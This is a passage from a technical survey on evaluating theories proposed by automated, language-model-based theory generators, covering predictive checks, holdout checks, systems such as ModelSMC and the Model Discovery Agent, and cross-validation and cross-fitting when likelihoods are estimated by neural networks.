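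*OneFlowSBI* (2026) is more relevant because it checks the learned likelihood as well as the posterior. For each simulated dataset, it ranks every measured value among 399 draws from the learned likelihood at the true parameters. On most tasks the likelihoods were well calibrated. On a task with 92 irrelevant noise measurements, the likelihood was too narrow for some measurements and too wide for others, and the posterior was clearly overconfident.

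*Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) describes the system closest to a theory generator among these. It combines a search over programs with neural estimates of their parameters. In 200 simulated cases of a damped oscillator with three parameters, the estimates were mildly overconfident. That is a small sample for this test. The 95% regions should contain the truth in about 190 cases, give or take 3, so a true coverage of 92% would be hard to tell from 95%. The cases also came from a known oscillator model, so they test the parameter estimates but not the choice of program.

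### Theories in plain language

All of these methods need a theory that somebody can calculate with or run. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of hypothesis discovery with language models, notes that a deterministic solver can correctly derive the predictions of a hypothesis written in a formal language. Bengio and colleagues also allow theories in ordinary language, which need a translator. If the translator is a language model, it may supply knowledge that the theory lacks, because it was trained on a great deal of scientific text.

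Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *BoxingGym*, around this kind of translation. A language model acting as a scientist runs experiments in one of ten simulated environments and then writes a short explanation. Another model, the novice, receives the explanation but none of the experimental data, and has to predict new outcomes. The benchmark compares the novice's error with the error from always guessing the average outcome over randomly chosen settings. In one environment, the task is to predict the length of a dugong, a marine mammal, from its age. A novice with rough prior knowledge of how animals grow could beat the constant guess even if the explanation were empty.

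A control can separate the theory's contribution from the translator's. The developer gives the same translator the original theory, no theory, and a scrambled theory that keeps the vocabulary but reverses or swaps the claims, and scores all three sets of forecasts on the same records. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the theory correctly implies this. The average log scores per flip might then be:

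| What the translator receives | Translator that uses the theory | Translator that relies on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original theory (70% heads) | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| No theory | −0.69 | −0.61 |
| Reversed theory (30% heads) | −0.95 | −0.61 |

With the original theory the two translators are indistinguishable. The other rows show that only one of them used it.

Withholding the theory is not enough by itself, because mentioning dugongs may lead the translator to recall a growth curve. The scrambled version contains the same cues, so it controls for this. But a capable translator might recognize a famous equation with a sign reversed and silently correct it. Invented variable names make that harder, though the developer must then use them in all three versions. The control can also undervalue a true theory, because adding the theory does not improve the score if the translator already knows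 what the theory claims.

The size of the gain may be hard to measure. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which uses seven of the BoxingGym environments, reports that the explain-to-a-novice score varied a great deal. Its system writes theories as probabilistic programs, which avoids most of the translation problem. Converting a plain-language theory into a program and scoring that has a similar advantage, because a reader can inspect what the translator added. But the score applies to the program, so someone still has to judge whether the program represents the original theory fairly.

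### Programs that only a network can run

Even a theory written as a program may depend on a neural network for its meaning. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Neural Theorizer, which takes a pair of observations, from before and after a change, and infers a short sequence of symbols to explain the change. The symbols have no meaning until a learned transition model turns each one into a change in the network's internal representation of the scene, so the program cannot run without that model.

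Baek and colleagues test whether an inferred program is a reusable theory by applying it to a second starting point that underwent the same hidden change. In one task, an object moves around a 10 × 10 grid. A baseline that compressed each explanation into a single list of continuous numbers reproduced the original pair with an accuracy of 0.975, but its accuracy on the second starting point was 0.001. The researchers interpret this to mean that its "theory" had stored the answer. The Neural Theorizer scored 0.914 on the original pair and 0.911 on the second starting point. On sequences of moves longer than any in training, it scored 0.853 and 0.845, respectively.

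The transfer test therefore catches theories that merely contain the answer. But the same transition model runs the program both times, so a good result doesn't show how much of the knowledge is in the program and how much is in the network. Baek and colleagues could also compare the learned symbols with the true operations, because they had built the environments. They caution that the symbols aren't guaranteed to match human concepts or real causes, and real-world observations don't come with a list of true operations for comparison.

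## Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check needs only simulations from a theory, whereas the scoring methods described so far need the probability that the theory gives to the real records, or an estimate of it. The developer fits the theory to the data, uses it to simulate datasets, and looks for a feature in which the real data differ from nearly all the simulated ones. If a theory scored well only because a network overrated it, its simulations will often look quite unlike the real records.

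### Twenty days of rain

The check has four steps:

1. Draw a setting of the theory's parameters from the posterior.
2. Run the theory at that setting to produce a replicated dataset of the same size as the real one.
3. Compute a discrepancy, meaning a number that summarizes some feature of a dataset, for both the replicated and the real data.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and see where the real value falls among the replicated ones.

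The posterior predictive p-value is the share of replicated datasets whose discrepancy is at least as large as the real one:

p = P(d(y_rep) ≥ d(y_obs) | y_obs)

When small values are the suspicious ones, the developer counts the replicated datasets at or below the real value instead.

Suppose a weather record has five wet days, then six dry, five wet and four dry. One theory is that every day has the same unknown probability of rain, θ, whatever happened the day before. With a flat prior, ten wet days out of 20 give a posterior for θ centered on 0.5 and mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. The replicated records switch between wet and dry about nine times on average, but the real record switches only three times. Just 0.8% of replicated records have three switches or fewer, so the theory fails the check.

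A correct likelihood would also have counted against the theory of independent days. In one rival theory, the weather tends to persist. The first day is equally likely to be wet or dry, and the weather switches on each later day with an unknown probability, again with a flat prior. The record is about 100 times as probable under the rival, a difference of 4.6 nats. If an estimator overrates the theory of independent days by 6 nats, that theory scores 1.4 nats higher than the rival. The predictive check still rejects it, because counting switches in simulated records doesn't involve the estimated likelihood.

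The result depends heavily on which discrepancy is used. If the developer had counted wet days instead of switches, the p-value would have been 0.56. The theory reproduces the number of wet days easily because the posterior for θ came from that number.

*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2023) traces the method to Guttman in 1967 and Rubin in 1984. Gelman, Meng and Stern extended it in 1996 to discrepancies that depend on the parameters as well as the data. One example is the squared distance between each record and its predicted value, divided by the predicted variance and averaged over the records. The developer computes this for both the real and the replicated data at every parameter draw, and counts how often the replicated value is larger.

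### Using the data twice

The number of wet days was a poor discrepancy because the same data were used to fit the theory and to test it. Suppose, for example, that a theory models 25 readings as draws from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, and the readings average 30. Under a flat prior, the posterior for the mean centers on 30, and so do the averages of the replicated datasets. Half of these averages are above 30, so the p-value for the average is exactly 0.5. It would be 0.5 whatever the readings averaged, even if they did not come from a normal distribution.

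With a normal prior for the mean, centered on μ₀ with variance σ₀², Moran and colleagues give the p-value as

p = 1 − Φ( (1 − ρ)(ȳ − μ₀) / √((1 + ρ)σ²/n) ), with ρ = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²/n)

where ȳ is the average of the n readings, σ² is their variance under the theory, and Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. A flat prior corresponds to ρ = 1, which makes the numerator zero. Suppose instead that the prior is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. An average of 30 is then three standard deviations from what the prior predicted, but the p-value is still 0.48. A related check, which Box proposed in 1980, draws the parameters from the prior instead of the posterior. It gives about 0.001 here and so reveals the conflict.

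Statisticians call a p-value calibrated if it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when the theory is correct. A threshold of 0.05 then rejects correct theories 5% of the time. Posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around 0.5, so the check rejects too rarely, including when the theory is wrong. In the rain example, if we hold the number of wet days at ten, only 182 of the 184,756 possible orderings have three switches or fewer, a share of 0.001. The ordinary check gave 0.008, which understated the evidence against independent days.

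In 2000, Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura worked out when the problem arises. In large samples, the p-value is calibrated if the discrepancy is independent of the parameter estimates, and it approaches 0.5 if the two are perfectly correlated. Most discrepancies fall in between, and Moran and colleagues note that it is often hard to tell where.

Robins and co-authors also proposed a correction, in which the developer treats replicated datasets as if they were real, computes a p-value for each, and finds where the original p-value ranks among them. This restores calibration but may not help detect a wrong theory. Moran and colleagues show this with readings from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average of many readings varies as much as a single reading. When the discrepancy is the average, the corrected p-value is uniform whether the readings are normal or Cauchy,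 so it can't be used to distinguish the two.

Bayarri and Berger, also in 2000, removed the overlap itself by drawing parameters from a posterior that leaves out the information in the discrepancy. This partial predictive check is calibrated, but the calculation can be difficult and the developer has to repeat it for every discrepancy. If the discrepancy contains all the data's information about the parameters, as the average does in the normal example, the check can revert to Box's version.

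One defense of the ordinary check is that it is a diagnostic, not a test. A p-value of 0.5 for the average correctly indicates that the fitted theory reproduces the average. A scientist who wants to improve a theory needs to know which features it fails to reproduce, and can often see them in a plot without computing a p-value. This is a good defense when a person reads the plots and knows that a pass means little. It is much weaker for a program that accepts every theory with a p-value above 0.05, because the program uses the check as a test.

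### Holding back part of the data

A simpler way to avoid using the data twice is to divide them. The holdout predictive check of Moran and colleagues works as follows:

1. Split the records into a fitting part and a new part.
2. Compute the posterior from the fitting part alone.
3. Draw parameters from this posterior and simulate replicated data of the same size as the new part.
4. Find the share of replicated datasets whose discrepancy exceeds that of the new part.

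In the normal example with a flat prior and two parts of n readings each, the p-value is

p = 1 − Φ( (ȳ_new − ȳ_fit) / √(2σ²/n) )

If the theory is correct, the denominator is exactly the standard deviation of the difference between the averages, so the p-value is uniformly distributed. If the readings are Cauchy, the typical size of the difference stays the same as the number of readings grows, while the denominator shrinks. With σ = 1 and a two-sided threshold of 5%, the check rejects the normal theory about 83% of the time with 25 readings in each part and 91% with 100. The ordinary check, using the same discrepancy, gives a p-value of 0.5 every time.

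Moran and colleagues prove that the holdout p-value is calibrated in large samples for any discrepancy that is approximately normally distributed, under standard conditions on the posterior. They also compared the two checks in experiments:

| Theory and data | Ordinary check | Holdout check |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with 100 coefficients and 50 records, overfitted through a loose prior | p stays near 0.5 | p falls to near 0 |
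| Topic model of *New York Times* articles with up to 1,000 topics | Never rejects | Begins to reject beyond 200 topics |
| Linear factor model fitted to nonlinear data | Rejects 12.6% of the time | Rejects 63.2% of the time |

The holdout check was not perfectly calibrated in the factor model when the theory was correct, and it still missed more than a third of the wrong fits.

Li and Huggins independently developed almost the same method. In 2022 they showed by experiment that an earlier version of the holdout check was not calibrated, and Moran and colleagues then corrected it. The corrected version is identical to Li and Huggins's single split predictive check. Li and Huggins showed that the probability of this check rejecting a moderately or badly wrong theory approaches one as the data grow. They also proposed a divided check, which uses the p-values from several splits.

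Splitting the data leaves fewer records for each purpose. The p-value also changes with the split, and the method cannot use a discrepancy that must be computed on all the records together. For a sequence such as the weather record, the developer would have to hold back a block of consecutive days, since picking days at random would destroy the switches.

A holdout predictive check can test a theory that exploits the estimator on records the generator has not seen, using a scorer that does not depend on the estimator. It also tests each theory on its own, so it can reject all 10,000 theories in a set if all of them are poor, which ranking them by log score may not reveal.

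### Choosing the discrepancy

A dataset has many features, and a check examines only the one the developer chose. A scientist who knows the subject might choose the length of dry spells because a farmer's decisions depend on it. A developer with thousands of theories to examine may want to automate this choice. *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024) describes an early step toward doing so. Its system represents candidate theories as probabilistic programs, fits them, and looks for discrepancies between the data and samples from each fitted program's posterior predictive distribution.

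Anyone who looks through enough features of a dataset will find a strange one. If a correct theory is put through 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of rejecting it, at least one will reject it 64% of the time. A person or a language model can avoid this by searching for a suspicious feature in the data used for fitting, then testing only that feature on the held-out data. Repeated checks on the same held-out data bring the problem back.

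A generator with advance access to the discrepancy can propose a theory that matches it and little else. For instance, it could propose that every 20-day period has exactly three switches, at random places. Every replicated record then has three switches, and the theory passes. This can happen without anyone intending it. If the generator's reward includes passing the check, training will favor theories that reproduce the checked feature, whether or not they get anything else right.

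A vague theory can also pass the check. Suppose a theory makes every number of switches from 0 to 19 equally likely. Four of these 20 numbers are three or lower, so the p-value is 0.2. The table compares the four theories on the original record and on a new 20-day period that has five switches.

| Theory | p-value for the original three switches | Probability of five switches in the new period |
|---|---|---|
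| Independent days | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| Weather tends to persist | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Every number of switches equally likely | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Always exactly three switches | 1.00 | 0 |

The new period eliminates the theory built to match the check. The vague theory survives, but its log score is 0.86 nats below that of the theory of persistent weather, and further periods would usually widen the gap. A predictive check does not favor precise theories over vague ones, so a developer needs the log score as well.

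Moran and colleagues saw the same weakness in their topic models, where the holdout check did not reject models with too few topics. They explain that an overly simple model can spread its predictions widely enough to cover the data, which makes the misfit hard to detect.

These examples suggest hiding some discrepancies from the generator and using several that respond to different kinds of failure. A hidden discrepancy can still be useless if, for example, it is the same for every dataset. The largest value in a dataset can also be a poor choice, because it can have nearly the same distribution under two quite different theories.

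### When a neural network supplies the draws

The rain example used exact draws from the posterior for θ. For a complicated theory, a neural network often supplies the draws, so the check tests the theory and the network together.

If the network is overconfident, its draws are too close together and the replicated datasets vary too little, so a correct theory may fail. In the extreme case of the normal example, the network returns a single best value for the mean instead of a range. The replicated averages then have a standard deviation of √(σ²/n) instead of √(2σ²/n), and a holdout check with a nominal threshold of 5% rejects a correct theory about 17% of the time. If the draws are too widely spread, the replicated data vary too much and a wrong theory can pass, much as a vague one does.

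Sennhenn-Reulen (2025), in *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)*, distinguishes simulation-based calibration, which tests the computation, from a holdout predictive check, which tests whether the theory fits real data. Running the calibration test first makes a failed predictive check easier to interpret, but the network's draws may still be poor when the theory is wrong and the real data look unlike anything the network trained on.

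The check is no longer independent of the network if the network also produces the replicated data. For example, the earlier network misses a theory's implied 30% chance of heads and returns the coin's familiar 70%. If it also simulates flips "under the theory", those will come up heads about 70% of the time too, and the real flips will look typical. Replicated data have to come from a program, an exact calculation or a translator that has passed the scrambled-theory control.

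Developers can also use the learned estimator in the discrepancy. Moran and colleagues often use the negative log-likelihood, a natural choice when the likelihood can be computed. If a network estimates it instead, the check can still work, because it compares the real data with the theory's own simulations rather than with other theories. In the earlier example, the theory was that a coin lands heads 1% of the time, and the network overestimated the log-likelihood of eight heads in ten flips by 19 nats, returning −13.8. More than 99.9% of runs simulated from this theory contain two heads or fewer, and their correct log-likelihoods are all above −6. If the network gets these common cases roughly right, the real flips stand out and the theory fails the check. A larger error, however, could make the real flips look as probable as the simulated ones. Using the number of heads as the discrepancy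 would avoid this risk.

### ModelSMC

The system closest to a theory generator with a learned likelihood estimator is ModelSMC, from Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*. Its theories are simulators in code, and a language model writes and revises them. The system maintains a population of candidate programs and repeats three steps:

1. When a few programs hold most of the weight, resample the population so that highly weighted programs multiply and others disappear.
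2. Copy some programs unchanged and have the language model rewrite the rest, using the recent ancestors of each program and written feedback on their performance.
3. Weight each program by the estimated likelihood of the real data, averaged over the prior for its parameters.

To compute the weights, the system simulates data from each program and passes them to TabPFN, a neural network that other researchers had trained to make predictions from tables. TabPFN doesn't have to be retrained for each program, which saves a lot of computation. Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the method converges to the correct posterior over programs as the population grows, but the proof assumes exact likelihoods. They list bias from the estimated likelihoods as one of the method's limitations.

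In a test without a language model, the system had to identify the correct model among 20 known statistical models. The correct model came to dominate the population, with a share of up to about 80%. This is evidence that the resampling and weighting steps work, but a search over only 20 models has little chance of finding an estimator's worst errors.

Wahl and colleagues then tried three larger problems: a simulated epidemic, potassium regulation in the kidney, and the electrical activity of neurons. They compared the full method with a version that keeps a single program and rewrites it each time. The table gives the median negative log-likelihood of the best program over ten runs (lower is better).

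| Problem | Full ModelSMC | Single program |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | −45,835 | −57,028 |
| Neurons | 256.0 | 243.3 |
| Kidney | 42.9 | 36.5 |

The single-program version had the better median on all three, although Wahl and colleagues describe the methods as comparable. The weights depend on estimated likelihoods, so a better median could come from a better theory or from one whose likelihood the estimator overestimates more.

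Predictive simulations offer some evidence on this point. In the kidney problem, the researchers removed the mechanism for the hormone aldosterone from an existing simulator and asked the system to replace it. The data were 40 measurements of potassium and aldosterone, taken at five times under four diets. The highly weighted programs had mechanisms similar to the one removed, and their simulations followed the measurements closely. For the neurons, the system started from a standard model and ten real recordings. Adding a slow, M-type potassium current ranked first among the possible extensions in nine of ten runs, and the best program's simulated voltages resembled the recordings more than the standard model's did.

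The plotted simulations come from running the programs, so they would probably have exposed a program that almost never produced such data. They are a weaker check, however, because the plots show the same measurements that set the weights, and because neural networks supplied the parameter draws. A holdout version would fit the programs to some of the neuron recordings and test them on the others, though there are only ten recordings to split.

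### The Model Discovery Agent

In Kevin Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent*, a predictive check helps to steer the search. The system holds a pool of candidate models, runs the experiment on which they disagree most, and updates their weights. If the best model predicts badly, the system asks a language model for new candidates. The discrepancy for a single result is the relative error,

|observed − predicted| / max(|observed|, c)

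where the small constant c prevents division by a number near zero. The system takes the median of these errors over the new result and, by default, all the earlier ones, and requests new models when the median exceeds a threshold.

Murphy's algorithm scores a new result before fitting any model to it, so the error on that result tests a forecast. Once the system adds candidates and refits the pool, the result is part of the fitting data, and Murphy says that later comparisons measure only how well the models fit. The chemistry experiments departed from the algorithm by using errors from the previous fit, so a surprising result could trigger new proposals one experiment late. The median error can also hide an important failure, since one very large error among four small ones barely changes it.

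The chemistry benchmark has 57 artificial reactions, each with a hidden law that relates the reaction rate to seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity. Murphy ran each reaction three times, starting with three measurements and letting the system choose 22 more. A run passed if the final law accurately predicted the rate under new conditions. The Model Discovery Agent passed 74.9% of runs after 20 measurements and 78.4% after 25. An earlier system, LLM-AutoSciLab, passed 15.8% at both points. Because the laws were tested under new conditions, these results are stronger evidence than a good fit to the original measurements would be.

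After 15 measurements, the language model's proposals had raised the full system's pass rate 33 percentage points above that of a version restricted to nine standard laws. But the language model also proposed laws before any check had run, so this comparison does not show how much the predictive check contributed.

Murphy also describes a way to inflate a theory's score that requires no neural likelihood estimator. A theory's likelihood is an average over the allowed range of its parameters, which the language model proposes after seeing the data. If it narrows the range tenfold around the best fit for each of four parameters, the average can rise by a factor of nearly 10,000, or 9.2 nats, even though the theory's best predictions do not change. Murphy suggests fixing the ranges on physical grounds before seeing the results, or judging newly proposed ranges only on later data. The main chemistry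 runs used an approximation that does not include this average directly, but Murphy cautions that the ranges still matter there.

LLM-AutoSciLab's errors were extremely large at ten measurements. Murphy found that it was comparing the training scores of some candidate laws with the validation scores of others. Laws with nearly as many constants as measurements won because they scored very well on the training data. When Murphy changed the code to rank every candidate on the same validation data, the error at ten measurements fell by a factor of about nine.

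## Cross-validation when both the theory and the estimator are learned

Murphy's correction to LLM-AutoSciLab relied on validation data. If the likelihoods were exact, a developer would not need to hold out any records, because a theory's likelihood already measures how well it forecasts.

### The forecasts inside a likelihood

By the chain rule of probability, the log-likelihood of n records is a sum of log scores, each for one record given the records before it:

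log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a theory says only that a coin has some fixed chance of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. After h heads in m flips, the theory gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(m + 2) on the next flip. If the flips are heads, heads, tails, their predicted probabilities are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/12, a log probability of −2.48 nats. If the tails had come first, the probabilities would have been 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, with the same product. Statisticians call this product the marginal likelihood, because it averages over the unknown chance of heads. Each forecast depends only on earlier flips, so the score can't be raised by fitting the parameter to the flip being predicted.

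Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the marginal likelihood is itself a form of cross-validation. Leave-p-out cross-validation removes p of the n records, fits the theory to the rest, and averages the log scores of the removed records over every possible choice of p. Adding up these averages for every p from 1 to n gives the log marginal likelihood exactly. The three flips confirm this:

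| Flips left out | Average log score of those flips |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.69 |
| 2 | −0.87 |
| 1 | −0.92 |
| Sum | −2.48 |

With n records there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible test sets, but a single integral covers them all.

A theory's wording can still include the data. The theory that ten flips must come out in exactly the observed order forecasts every flip perfectly, so its log loss is zero. In an exact Bayesian comparison, the prior offsets this advantage. If the prior halves with each extra bit in a theory's description, listing ten flips lowers its log prior by at least ten bits, or 6.9 nats. The fair-coin theory has a log loss of ten bits because it forecasts 50% for each flip. The protection depends on fixing the prior before seeing the data and calculating every likelihood correctly.

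The marginal likelihood also has a weakness, because when all the records are left out, the score depends entirely on the prior for the parameters. Fong and Holmes simulated 100 records from a straight line and compared a constant, a line and a curve. With an extremely vague prior on the slope, the marginal likelihood was 2 nats higher for the constant than for the line. They suggest using some of the records for preparatory training and scoring only the later forecasts. With 10% of the records set aside for this, the line scored highest under every prior they tried. Preparatory training should also reduce the gain from narrowing parameter ranges after seeing the data, which Murphy warned about, because the early forecasts benefit most from that narrowing.

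### What a learned estimate loses

A neural network's estimate of the likelihood need not be a sum of scores for individual forecasts. If the network returns one number for the whole dataset, nothing guarantees that this number reflects how well the theory would have predicted each record.

Estimating one record at a time is better, but the total is a fair forecasting score only if the probabilities of the possible outcomes sum to one and the network has not trained on the records. Suppose a network memorized during training that the third flip was tails. When it predicts that flip from the first two, it returns 0.9 for tails instead of the 0.25 the theory implies, which wrongly raises the theory's score by 1.28 nats. Even when a network meets both conditions, its output may not depend on the theory, as with the network that returned 70% for the coin whatever the theory implied.

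By the chain rule, an exact likelihood is the same for any order of the records. A developer can therefore check the network with little computation by giving it the records in several orders and comparing the totals. Any difference is estimator error, but matching totals are little evidence of accuracy, since a network that always returns 70% gives the same total in every order.

### K-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation

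Since a learned likelihood does not reliably give higher scores to theories that predict better, the developer has to hold out records explicitly. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the records at random into k groups, called folds. For each fold, the developer fits a model to the other folds and scores it on that fold, so every record receives one score from a model fitted without it. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each record is its own fold.

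K-fold scores are slightly pessimistic because each model learns from fewer records than the final model will. Leave-one-out nearly removes this bias, but it penalizes complicated theories too lightly. In Fong and Holmes's example, the gap in score between the true line and the unnecessary curve shrank as the share of records used for fitting grew.

Leave-one-out also appears to require as many fits as there are records. Importance sampling can reduce this to one. The developer fits the theory to all n records, draws S parameter settings θ from the posterior, and then gives less weight to the settings that owe their place to record i:

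p(yᵢ | other records) ≈ 1 ÷ [ (1/S) × Σ 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ) ]

A few draws can dominate this average. If the record has probability 0.1 under 3,999 draws and 0.00001 under one, that one draw cuts the estimate from 0.1 to 0.029. In some problems the weights have infinite variance.

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, address this with Pareto smoothing. The method fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights and replaces them with typical values from that distribution. This introduces a small bias but makes the estimate much steadier. The fitted shape parameter, k̂, is also a diagnostic, because a high value means that a few draws dominate. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) advises against trusting the result for any record with k̂ above 0.7. In its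 example with 105 protein datasets, exact leave-one-out would have taken 125 days and ten-fold cross-validation about five days. The smoothed method took less than a minute, but several records exceeded the threshold. When many records exceed it, *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) recommends k-fold cross-validation instead.

The reweighting removes a record's influence on the parameters, but not on the theory's wording or the estimator's weights. If a theory states that it rained on 12 May, every posterior draw gives that record the same probability, so the importance weights are all equal and k̂ gives no warning. The same happens if the estimator has memorized the record and gives it the same probability at every parameter setting.

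### A hundred days and 10,000 readings

Suppose it rains on a random half of 100 days. A generator has 10,000 yes-or-no readings taken the evening before each day, all unrelated to rain. Each of its theories has the form "reading j matches the next day's weather with probability q". The likelihoods are exact, so there is no estimator error.

The generator searches all 100 days and finds a reading that matches on 69 of them, about what we'd expect from the luckiest of 10,000 readings. The developer divides the days into five folds of 20. For each fold, they estimate q from the other 80 days and score the theory on the 20 left out. If the matches are spread evenly, each estimate of q is near 0.69 and the theory matches about 14 of the 20 held-out days in every fold, so it seems to have passed five tests.

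But the generator chose the reading because it matched those held-out days. To cross-validate the theory properly, the developer has to rerun the generator for each fold on only the other 80 days. The best reading then matches about 57 of those 80 days but only about 10 of the 20 held-out days, which is no better than chance.

| | Reading chosen once, from all 100 days | Reading chosen again for each fold |
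|---|---|---|
| Typical estimate of q | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Matches among 20 held-out days | 14 | 10 |
| Log score over all 100 days | −62 | −79 |
| Compared with forecasting 50% every day | 7 nats better | 10 nats worse |

The first column tests only the estimate of q. The textbook chapter *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes the same fault in selecting variables for a regression, where resampling cannot measure the effect of a selection step done outside the resampling.

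### What each fold must repeat

With a learned estimator, more steps can carry information from the held-out records into the score.

| Step done once, using all the records | What the fold scores then fail to reveal |
|---|---|
| Generating theories | The theory's wording or structure fits accidents in the held-out records |
| Fitting parameters | The parameter values fit those accidents |
| Training the estimator on real records | The network rates the held-out records as probable because it remembers them |
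| Tuning, such as choosing the network's size, stopping point or prompts | The settings suit these particular records |
| Choosing the best of the finished theories | The winner was partly lucky on these records |

Even repeating every step does not make the scorer independent, because five networks trained on different parts of the same data can all misinterpret a theory in the same way, for instance by returning the coin's familiar 70%. Cross-validation therefore needs a scorer that does not use the estimator, at least for the final scores.

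Another limitation is that the five folds usually produce five different theories. In the rain example, the generator would probably choose a different reading each time. The average score then measures how well the whole procedure tends to work. The theory the developer adopts is generated from all the records, and it may be better or worse than the average suggests.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, given the input variables. A developer who wanted to know that model's error would do equally well with a cross-validation estimate from another dataset with the same inputs. In simulations of logistic regression and regularized models, the estimate tracked the true error only weakly. To assess one particular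 theory, a developer needs records that played no part in producing it, and must not revise the theory after scoring it.

### Nested cross-validation

Tuning is the step developers are most tempted to leave outside the folds, since it often involves only a few numbers. Cawley and Talbot (2010) measured the resulting bias in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They ran ten-fold cross-validation on 13 benchmarks, using a standard type of classifier with just two settings to tune, far fewer than the choices a theory generator makes. Tuning once on all the data gave a lower estimated error on every benchmark than tuning afresh in each fold, and the difference was statistically significant on 11 of them. On a breast cancer dataset, the estimate was 26.3% instead of 27.5%, a difference as large as those that often separate competing algorithms.

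Tuning can also make the model itself worse. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 small datasets and tuned a classifier on each to minimize its four-fold cross-validation error. The cross-validation error kept falling, but after 30 to 40 steps the true error began to rise. Gao and colleagues later found the same pattern with reward models, but Cawley and Talbot used no learned scorer, so repeatedly optimizing a score computed on a limited number of records was enough to produce it.

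The Bayesian marginal likelihood did not prevent this either. Cawley and Talbot compared a simple classifier with a more flexible version that had a separate setting for each input variable. They tuned both to maximize an approximate marginal likelihood. On a heart disease dataset, the flexible version had the higher marginal likelihood, but its error rate was 19.8%, against 16.7% for the simple one. By the chain rule, the marginal likelihood is a valid forecasting score for settings fixed in advance, but not for settings chosen to maximize it on the same data. Averaging over the settings, as exact Bayesian inference does, avoids the problem, and Cawley and Talbot recommend it for very small datasets.

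Their remedy for the biased estimates is nested cross-validation:

1. Divide the records into outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining records into inner folds, and use these to choose the settings.
3. Fit a model with the chosen settings to all the records outside the outer fold.
4. Score this model on the outer fold.
5. Repeat for each outer fold and average the scores.

For a theory generator, step 2 would include every choice that depends on results: which prompts to use, when to stop searching, and which theory to keep. With five outer folds, five inner folds and ten settings to compare, the procedure takes 5 × (5 × 10 + 1) = 255 runs. Tuning by ordinary five-fold cross-validation and then fitting a final model takes 51.

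### Cross-fitting

Economists and epidemiologists face a similar problem when they use machine learning to estimate the effect of, say, a medical treatment. They need one model to predict who receives the treatment and another to predict the outcome. If the models train on the same people whose data enter the final calculation, their errors on those people are too small. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) explains that the calculation uses these errors to correct its bias, so the correction may also be too small.

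The usual solution is cross-fitting. As *Double Machine Learning based Program Evaluation under Unconfoundedness* (2020) describes it, the researcher divides the sample into folds, trains the models on all but one fold, uses them to make predictions for the fold left out, and repeats this for each fold. The researcher then pools the predictions and uses the whole sample for the final estimate. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the resulting errors are the same as those from k-fold cross-validation. In its simulations, statistical conclusions drawn without cross-fitting were often unreliable.

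Cross-fitting scores a theory on each record with an estimator that was not trained on that record. For example, five estimators can each score a different 20 of the 100 days after training on the other 80, so the generator's reward covers all 100. This stops the search from favoring theories that score well because an estimator memorized its training records. It does not cross-validate the generator, whose reward still depends on every record, so a final check needs an outer fold withheld from both the generator and the estimators.

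Sharing training data between the two learned models can also cause harm. *Machine learning for causal inference* (2020) distinguishes single cross-fitting, in which both models train on the same part of the sample, from double cross-fitting, in which each has its own part. With 100 records, single cross-fitting would train the generator and the estimator on the same 80 and score the result on the other 20. Holding out those 20 would make the final score fair in that respect, but the generator would have searched for theories using an inflated reward, computed on records the estimator had trained on. Double cross-fitting would give 40 records to the estimator, 40 to the generator and 20 to the test, leaving each model with less training data. The number of folds has to be chosen empirically. In one example in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), five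 folds gave more precise estimates than two, but the paper warns that this is not a general rule.

The analogy with causal inference has an important limit. Researchers there combine cross-fitting with a formula designed so that small errors in the learned models nearly cancel out of the answer, but the log-likelihood lacks this property. If an estimator overrates a theory by 2 nats, the theory's score rises by 2 nats, however carefully the developer has divided the records.

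### Cheaper versions

Complete five-fold cross-validation takes about five times as much compute as a single run, which may be infeasible for a large network. The parts a developer can safely omit depend on where the real records are used.

An estimator trained only on simulations, before anyone consulted the real records, can be used in every fold without retraining. TabPFN, the pretrained network in ModelSMC, could be reused this way if its original training data did not include the records. With the sequential method of Papamakarios and colleagues, the folds could share only the first round. Later rounds would have to be rerun for each fold because they use the real observations to choose the simulation settings.

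Developers are unlikely to retrain a large language model from scratch for every fold, but they can keep the model fixed and restart the search each time, using only the records outside the fold. If they have fine-tuned the model on project data, they also have to repeat the fine-tuning for each fold. This would catch the lucky reading in the rain example, but not records that the model memorized during its original training.

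When even five searches take too much compute, the developer can run a single fold by generating a theory from 80 records and scoring it on the other 20. The score is noisier, but it applies to one specific theory, as long as the developer keeps that theory instead of generating a new one from all 100 records.

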